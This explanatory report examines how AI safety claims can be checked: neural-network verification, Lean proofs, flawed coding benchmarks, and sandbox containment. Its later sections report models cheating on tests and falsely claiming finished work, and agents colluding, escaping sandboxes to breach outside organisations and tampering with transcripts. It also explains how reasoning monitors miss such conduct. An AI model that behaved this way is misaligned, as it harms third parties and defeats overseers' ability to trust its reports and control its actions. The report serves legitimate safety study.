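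Every known kind of evidence that no violating input exists can be long, and the 2017 version of Reluplex produced no evidence when it reached that verdict. Users had to trust the solver, which used floating-point arithmetic and so could make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored those errors and, for future work, proposed having the solver produce proofs that another program could check.

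They also found that one of their specifications didn't capture what they wanted. It said that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 of the 36 networks they tested violated it. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. An assessor who knew only that 35 networks had failed a safety property would have rejected a system that its developers considered fine.

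Even the properties that held describe the network's advice, which is useful only if it keeps aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### How large a network researchers can verify

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes each and about 13,000 weights. Researchers can now verify properties of much larger networks, but whether they can verify a given network depends on the property as well as the network's size. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network for the head-on property and 50 hours for one that covered a much wider range of inputs. It timed out on four networks for a third property.

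Most work since then has looked at local robustness, the property that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. A verifier can save time by computing a range of possible values for each node instead of tracking exact values. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of the precision this loses. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the simplest method gives a range of −4 to 4 for y₁ + y₂. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. A verifier using this method to check that y₁ + y₂ stays below 3 will return "unknown", although the property is true.

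Such methods never certify a false property. To get a definite answer, a verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases and try again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two graphics processors and got a definite answer for one benchmark property of an image classifier. They also ran their method on a network with about a billion weights, but only to measure memory use.

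*Veriphi* (2026) reports results for a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. For 4 of 10 sampled problems, the method verified that the model's plan would still meet the constraints if the figures in the problem changed by up to 5%. The model has about 8,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the result applies only to those four problems and variations within 5% of them.

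Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on the latest round, still calls neural-network verification an open problem. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but the organisers usually didn't know the right answer. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied an input they could run. So they would catch a tool that wrongly reported a property as proved only if another tool found a counterexample.

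Large language models are much harder to verify. A model that reads text in a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model has to try every input in the worst case. Verification is feasible only for sets of inputs with a structure that the verifier can exploit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one skill, closing quotation marks, in a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The proof applies to a version that the researchers constructed, which differs from the original model's mechanism, and it holds only for a declared set of prompts. The researchers know of a counterexample outside that set.

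### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 mathematical problems. Kang and Kim report that the press counted 722 manuscripts at release and that OpenAI's notes listed 719 by 9 October. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

A Lean proof has two parts that matter to an assessor: the statement and the argument for it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the argument follows one of a fixed set of rules, and that the last step gives exactly the statement at the top of the file. One rule, for example, is that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A together make a proof of B. The check doesn't depend on the reason for choosing each step, so someone who can't follow the argument can still run the kernel to learn whether it is valid.

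They do have to trust the kernel, and AI systems have found bugs in it. Kang and Kim describe two updates to Lean in 2026. The first fixed a bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and the second fixed three more found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent used one of these bugs to construct two "proofs" of a false statement. In logic, anything follows from a false statement, so someone could have used such a bug to make the kernel accept any claim. OpenAI used a version of Lean with these fixes for the October release, but nobody has proved that the current kernel is free of such bugs. Users can reduce the risk by checking important proofs with a second, independent program.

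Users also rely on the underlying theory being consistent, meaning it can't prove both a statement and its opposite. For a claim like "no input makes this program fail", consistency is enough to guarantee that the claim is true once proved. If it were false, some input would make the program fail, and a record of that run would amount to a proof that the claim is false. The theory would then prove both the claim and its opposite. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so users always have to assume it. The assumption is fairly safe, though, because everyone who uses the theory relies on it and mathematicians have studied such theories for about a century.

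The theorem's statement is a more likely source of error. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0, which makes "a − b is never negative" a theorem about natural numbers. Someone who reads it as ordinary subtraction would think that Lean had proved something false. A theorem can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other, so nothing can meet them. The kernel correctly accepts all such proofs, because they are valid proofs of the statements as written.

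One of the most striking results in OpenAI's catalogue states that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the distribution of primes, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. According to Kang and Kim, the catalogue lists the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". A number theorist still has to read the formal statement and confirm that its definitions are the usual ones. That takes expertise, but far less than proving the theorem would. For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, reviewers have to check the whole argument, and OpenAI warns that some of those results could have problems.

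### Basing AI safety on proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers should aim for proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, summarises the proposal as having three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

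Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to AI safety, but thinks its advocates promise too much.

He first objects that nobody can reason formally about a model's weights. Even a very small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant to the real model. The results from 2025 and 2026 mostly support his point about size. Rounding looks like a smaller problem, since the developers of PyRAT, a tool in the 2025 competition, say that its results account for rounding.

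Developers could get around the size problem by proving things about the software surrounding a model, just as the seL4 proof covers the kernel that programs run on. Kang and Kim recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that they are proved safe before deployment. This approach works for claims about access, such as "the agent cannot write to this disk". It doesn't help much if the agent's job is to give medical advice, because the danger lies in the advice, which the surrounding software is supposed to let through.

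Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that the proposal replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model is accurate. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what might go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. A DNA sequence is easy to write down, but a world model would have to predict its effects in the human body, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

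Kang and Kim accept that a proof moves the risk elsewhere, but they still think this is very useful. Thousands of proofs can share one checker, one theory and one library of definitions, so people can examine these much more carefully than they could examine each new system. Defenders could add that a written world model gives critics something specific to challenge. But Kang and Kim also say that developers can't share the link between the model and the real system in the same way, because it has to hold for each system they deploy. Their example is OpenAI's test environment before the July 2026 breach. The tests relied on the assumption that one component was only a channel for fetching software packages, but it could do more. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but wouldn't have stopped the agents from getting out.

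The world model for a kernel mostly describes a processor, which engineers designed and documented. If an AI system deals with people, its world model would have to describe those people, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right in that case.

Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write formally verified software. OpenAI's release gives some reason to expect this to get easier, since models that can prove new theorems in Lean may also be able to prove things about programs. But he doesn't think verified software can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary software at the tasks it is best at, so people will keep using it. And anyone can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

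### Writing down "does no harm"

The seL4 specification took about four person-months to write, a small part of the project's total effort. The engineers already knew what a kernel should do. If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, specifications like this one will become much more valuable, but easier proofs won't help with properties that nobody knows how to specify.

"The AI system does no harm" is easy to write as a formula:

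∀x ¬Harm(x), where x ranges over everything the system might do

The difficulty is in defining Harm. A surgeon cuts people open, and a doctor who gives an accurate diagnosis may cause great distress. Refusing a loan can hurt the applicant, but granting one they can't repay may hurt them more. The definition would have to specify what to compare each action with, how far into the future to look and whose interests count. It would also need a risk threshold, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to an injury, and a system that had to avoid every such chance could do almost nothing.

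Different people could write parts of a definition of harm. A programmer can specify that an agent never deletes customer records, an aviation engineer can say when two aircraft are too close, and a biologist can list DNA sequences known to be dangerous. Legislators have tried to cover harm more generally, but they use words like "reasonable", which courts must use expert judgment to interpret in each case. An AI system could draft a complete definition, but someone would still have to decide whether it matched what people care about. Wentworth had the same problem with a formal proof that a refrigerator was the best one for him.

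*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that if people could define correctness precisely for the tasks they give to neural networks, they probably wouldn't need the networks. This fits fuzzy tasks like recognising a bus in a picture, but not every task. For example, it is easy to say that two aircraft must not collide, but hard to write a program that prevents it. Harm seems to be hard to define precisely, as a bus is. In practice, developers can prove narrower claims, such as that an agent can't reach the payment system, and then argue informally that these make serious harm unlikely.

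Checking a proof written in Isabelle or Lean is far easier than finding it, and an assessor with no mathematical training can run the check. To know what the proof means for safety, the assessor also needs someone who can read the specification and judge the assumptions, such as a kernel programmer for seL4, though that person needn't have been able to find the proof. With a solver like the 2017 Reluplex, checking is easier than finding only when the property fails, because anyone can run the network on a violating input. If the solver reports that no such input exists, the assessor has to repeat the search or trust the solver. There is nothing to check yet for "does no harm", however capable the assessor is.

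## What passing a test suite shows

Programmers usually test their software and rarely prove it correct. AI developers also use tests to measure how well models write code. SWE-bench, one of their most widely used benchmarks, is a collection of real software faults for models to repair. A program tests whether each repair works, so nobody has to read the code. OpenAI found serious problems in two versions of the benchmark in 2026, even though this method seems close to an ideal low-effort check.

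### How SWE-bench scores a repair

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's programmers later fixed. For example, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the fault itself.

A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set, which OpenAI calls FAIL_TO_PASS, fails on the old code and passes on the programmers' fix. For Django, such a test might check that a username ending in a line break causes an error. The second set, which OpenAI calls PASS_TO_PASS, passes before and after that fix, so it catches repairs that break something else, for example by rejecting ordinary usernames. The model solves the problem only if every test in both sets passes.

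Someone who can't program can run these tests and read the result. Rerunning them on the next model takes very little effort, and they meet most of Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to verify. But the programmers who fixed the original fault wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to describe every acceptable repair.

OpenAI knew that this caused problems in the original 2023 benchmark. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it soon became standard for developers to report a new model's score on them.

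### Tests that reject correct repairs

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

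The auditors found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 7 had other faults.

One problem is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The original programmers added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. A model that gives its function another name fails, even if its code draws the diagrams correctly. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time. Models often fixed only the described fault and failed.

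The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find many overly lenient tests, because models tend to pass those.

Faulty tests can account for a larger share of a model's failures as models improve. If a model fails 300 of the 500 problems, the 82 with faulty tests can account for at most 27% of its failures. The leading model in early 2026 failed only about 96, so faulty tests could account for most of them.

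Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible for them, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one case, the tests required an option that the problem description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested its own models and those of two other companies, and all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. A high score therefore partly reflected what a model had seen in training.

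SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months by then, and three engineers had reviewed every problem to remove this kind of fault. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. This time OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks with an automated filter, which flagged 286 as suspicious based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had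 not flagged.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the rise did not reveal the problem. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix, or submitted an incomplete repair that weak tests accepted. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

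A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is. This may be only a nuisance for someone choosing a coding assistant, but it is more serious when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because the error then makes the model look safer. OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### Repairs that pass but aren't good enough

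METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied the opposite error, in which work passes the tests but the software's maintainers would reject it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small initial study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, 4 of which had passed, and concluded that none was ready to add to the project. All 4 passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission.

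The code still had some value, since 26 minutes is much less than 1.3 hours. The projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers didn't work on those projects.

METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems, and decided whether they would accept each repair. METR didn't tell them which repairs came from AI systems.

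The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68%. So even experts who know a project well don't always agree with its earlier decisions. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, and they would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some rejections were for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others were because the repair broke other code or didn't fix the reported fault.

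METR also checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a repair for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit found far more wrongful rejections, but it concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was small and not random, so the two results are compatible.

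The comparison is harder on the models than ordinary work would be, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally hear what the maintainer disliked and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Later models may also do better than the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the study gives good reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can finish 60% of real repairs.

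### Passing by cheating

A model can also pass by exploiting the tests instead of doing the work. This is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a successful cheat and an honest solution get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can't pass honestly.

The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests if they conflicted, and not to change the tests. A model that obeys must fail, so any model that passes has cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that neither the original human-written fix nor an empty patch passed the altered tests.

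Changing one expected result in a test suite so that it contradicts the task makes cheating easy to detect, because a single pass proves that the model cheated at least once. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks altered this way, but only 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles with the same kind of change.

The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. In another set of altered puzzles, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked it to implement the function and leave the tests alone. When the prompt told it to stop and explain any contradiction it found, the rate fell to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with directly contradictory tests, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but models then solved fewer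 ordinary problems.

Newer models still cheat on tasks like these. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures on impossible coding tasks from the 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. The two figures aren't comparable, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts lies about the result, and a model could do either without the other.

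Instructions also affect how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt told the model not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell only from 45% to 37.5%. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions and the tasks as well as the model. A low rate on impossible tasks also doesn't prove that the model is honest on possible ones, where it may have other reasons to cheat.

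On ordinary tasks, someone has to look for the cheating. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, the models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them what kind to look for. The researcher also finds that runs with cheating often achieve less but look better. These observations come mostly from personal experience with two Claude models on very hard tasks, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in everyday use.

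### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day. METR's method fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and T is the time horizon, the curve has the form

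P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the probability is one half.

The estimate depends on who or what decides that an attempt succeeded. In its study with maintainers, METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests, and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. (These are rough figures, because SWE-bench problems don't vary enough in length to fix the curve well.)

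METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
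- Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. The numbers differ so much because the tests contain few long tasks and the curve is fairly flat at those lengths. For example, if b is 0.5, the formula gives a time horizon of about 11 hours for a model that succeeds on 54% of eight-hour tasks, and about 257 hours for one that succeeds on 85% of them, which is far longer than any task in the tests.

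Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much work the model will finish honestly. But it could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes would make sense only if the shortcuts showed the ability the tasks were meant to measure, and finding a bug in a test is a different skill from writing a large program. Under all three methods, any cheating that METR didn't notice counts as success.

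METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. The tests recorded precisely what happened, but the assessors still needed expert judgment to decide what it meant for safety.

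### Refusal rates and other safety benchmarks

Passing a test suite shows that a piece of work gave the expected results on the inputs the suite covers. To conclude that the work is good, an assessor also has to accept the test writers' decisions about which behaviour matters, which inputs represent it, how much variation to allow and what counts as cheating. In SWE-bench, programmers made most of those decisions years before anyone used their tests to measure AI models.

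Safety benchmarks depend on similar decisions. To measure a refusal rate, a developer gives a model a set of harmful requests and counts how often it declines. This is as easy to run as SWE-bench once someone has decided which requests are harmful and how to label the answers. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from someone planning suicide, and a general answer about overdoses might help the nurse without giving the other person anything dangerous. As with Kaur's harm rates, the result for the same model depends on how strict the labeller is.

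A model can also get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so Anthropic measures how often Claude Opus 5 refuses harmless requests as well as how it responds to harmful ones. The company found that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives safety instructions, than when developers connect to it without them. Neither result necessarily applies to a customer who supplies different instructions.

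Developers can make test requests more realistic by taking them from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own final reply to each. It then labelled the replies automatically to estimate how often they contained disallowed content. This reflects ordinary use better than invented questions do, but OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the situations in which people use its models.

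Safety tests have kinds of error similar to those in SWE-bench. A labeller can reject a safe answer because it mentions a forbidden subject, or accept a harmful one because it uses unfamiliar words. Models may have seen published test questions in training, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Some of these errors are probably harder to find than in software, because a programmer can run a disputed fix to see what it does, but there is no equivalent way to check whether an answer about painkillers would have hurt someone.

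Running an existing test suite is far easier than doing the work it tests, and an assessor with no technical training can count the passes. A competent programmer can also confirm a specific fault in a test fairly easily, by submitting a correct repair and seeing that it fails the test. Deciding whether a suite as a whole measures the right thing is much harder. OpenAI needed several experienced engineers for each problem and still missed some faults in its first review. An assessor needs roughly the skill of a project's maintainers to judge a software suite, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a dangerous answer when judging a test of refusal rates. Even experts may disagree about which answers should count.

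## Whether an isolated test environment contains its agents

Developers test dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, inside a sandbox, a computing environment that they try to seal off from everything an agent could harm. Whether anything inside the sandbox can reach the internet is a yes-or-no question, but finding the answer can be hard. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during such tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Someone without technical expertise could have caught Anthropic's mistake, but OpenAI's was much harder to catch.

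### What "contained" can mean

The easiest claim to check is that the sandbox has no route to the internet, since this depends on how the machines are set up. Within minutes, an engineer can try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox and read the firewall's rules. A single successful connection disproves the claim. The engineer also has to look for indirect routes, because a sandbox with no internet connection of its own may still be able to reach another machine that has one.

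A stronger claim is that the sandbox has no known weakness left unfixed. Security researchers publish lists of flaws in common software, and a scanner can check the sandbox's software versions against those lists. But it takes a skilled team to work out which flaws matter in a particular setup and to notice mistakes that aren't on any list, such as a password that too many machines share. The team has to repeat this work as people discover new flaws and engineers change the system.

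The strongest claim is that the sandbox has no weaknesses. Passing tests can't establish this universal claim, as Kang and Kim argue, and a proof of isolation covers only the parts that someone has specified and verified. The claim also has to hold against the agent, which may be better at finding weaknesses than the people who built the sandbox. The agent's skill matters a lot if the sandbox relies on complicated software to keep the agent in, but not if the sandbox has no physical connection to any network.

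### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for AI developers. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, it reached several hundred rows of real data in a database.

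Neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic says that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal it sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself, and needed a process for verifying that sandboxes were sealed.

Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI had disclosed a worse one. Two days after that disclosure, on 23 July, Anthropic started to review its old test records. It found signs of internet access that day, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

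Even then, the review missed some records. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

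Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs in the original review. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open a website from inside the sandbox would have exposed the problem before the first run.

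The untested claim may also have made the models' behaviour worse. They had read that there was no internet access, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to replace factual statements of boundaries with instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left the connection open.

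Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor each run, and end it if the model goes outside the stated limits. It follows the same rules internally. But checking the connection wouldn't have prevented another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions with that access, so the relevant safety claim was about what the model would do.

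### OpenAI's tested sandbox

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called its test environment highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that had some. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents still got out through previously unknown weaknesses in the package service. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

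OpenAI was right that the sandbox had no direct connection, but the safety of the arrangement also depended on the package service having no weakness that an agent could use, which testing could not show. For example, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, engineers rebuilt the service after agents compromised it, and blocked the routes they knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

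The attack also involved far more agents than a tester might have planned for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they did things that none could have done alone. Asking one agent to escape would therefore have been too weak a test of the sandbox.

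Some of the other failures at OpenAI were easier to check for. OpenAI says that agents first set up a message board in May without exploiting any vulnerability, because they all had access to the same service. An engineer with two sandboxes could have tested whether one could leave a note for the other. On 19 July, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw that was already on a public list but had not been fixed. OpenAI says the flaw played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

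The tests gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. They came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The set includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some were probably impossible. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution, which is easy if the task's author can supply one that works. METR notes that without a working solution, it can be hard to tell whether a task is impossible or just very difficult.

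### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to discover that its sandbox was failing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, when the leaders of the response didn't yet understand that the agents had been working together.

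Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the breach the next day. That was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and almost eight weeks after the first warning.

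Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. By 5 July, it was clear without a subtle test that the agents had broken the rules of their environment. It was harder to judge what this meant for the next evaluation. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that a faulty service needed repair, while someone who knew about the events in May might have expected the agents to try again.

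### What monitoring adds

The traces of a breach can be easy to confirm. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Someone with little technical training could compare two such lists of credentials and see that the companies were probably investigating the same attack.

Finding and interpreting the traces takes much more work. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. With about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, on a small scale. OpenAI says that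 none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but confirming OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit. An assessor would be safer relying on records that the agent can't alter, such as a log kept by separate network equipment.

Monitoring is most useful when it leads someone to stop a run before it does harm. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had expanded that system after studying the incident. An alert helps only if people act on it, as the one on 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

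Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents and found that they would have missed the one that worried it most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor concluded that there was no real harm. A simple rule that flags any connection to an outside address doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic also tested monitors that block actions as they happen and says they catch the behaviour reliably.

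The traces are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. By then, its researchers had rerun the models with edited evidence and examined their internal activity, which takes far more expertise than reading a connection log.

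Finding a breach late still has some value because the victims can replace stolen passwords and fix their software, but it can't undo the copying of private data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, harmful software that Claude had published was available for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems.

Monitoring lets a developer rely on a more modest claim, that someone will stop an agent soon after it gets out. The developer can test this claim directly, unlike the claim that no weakness exists, by staging an escape and timing the response. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A successful drill still wouldn't show that the monitors can recognise an unfamiliar kind of escape.

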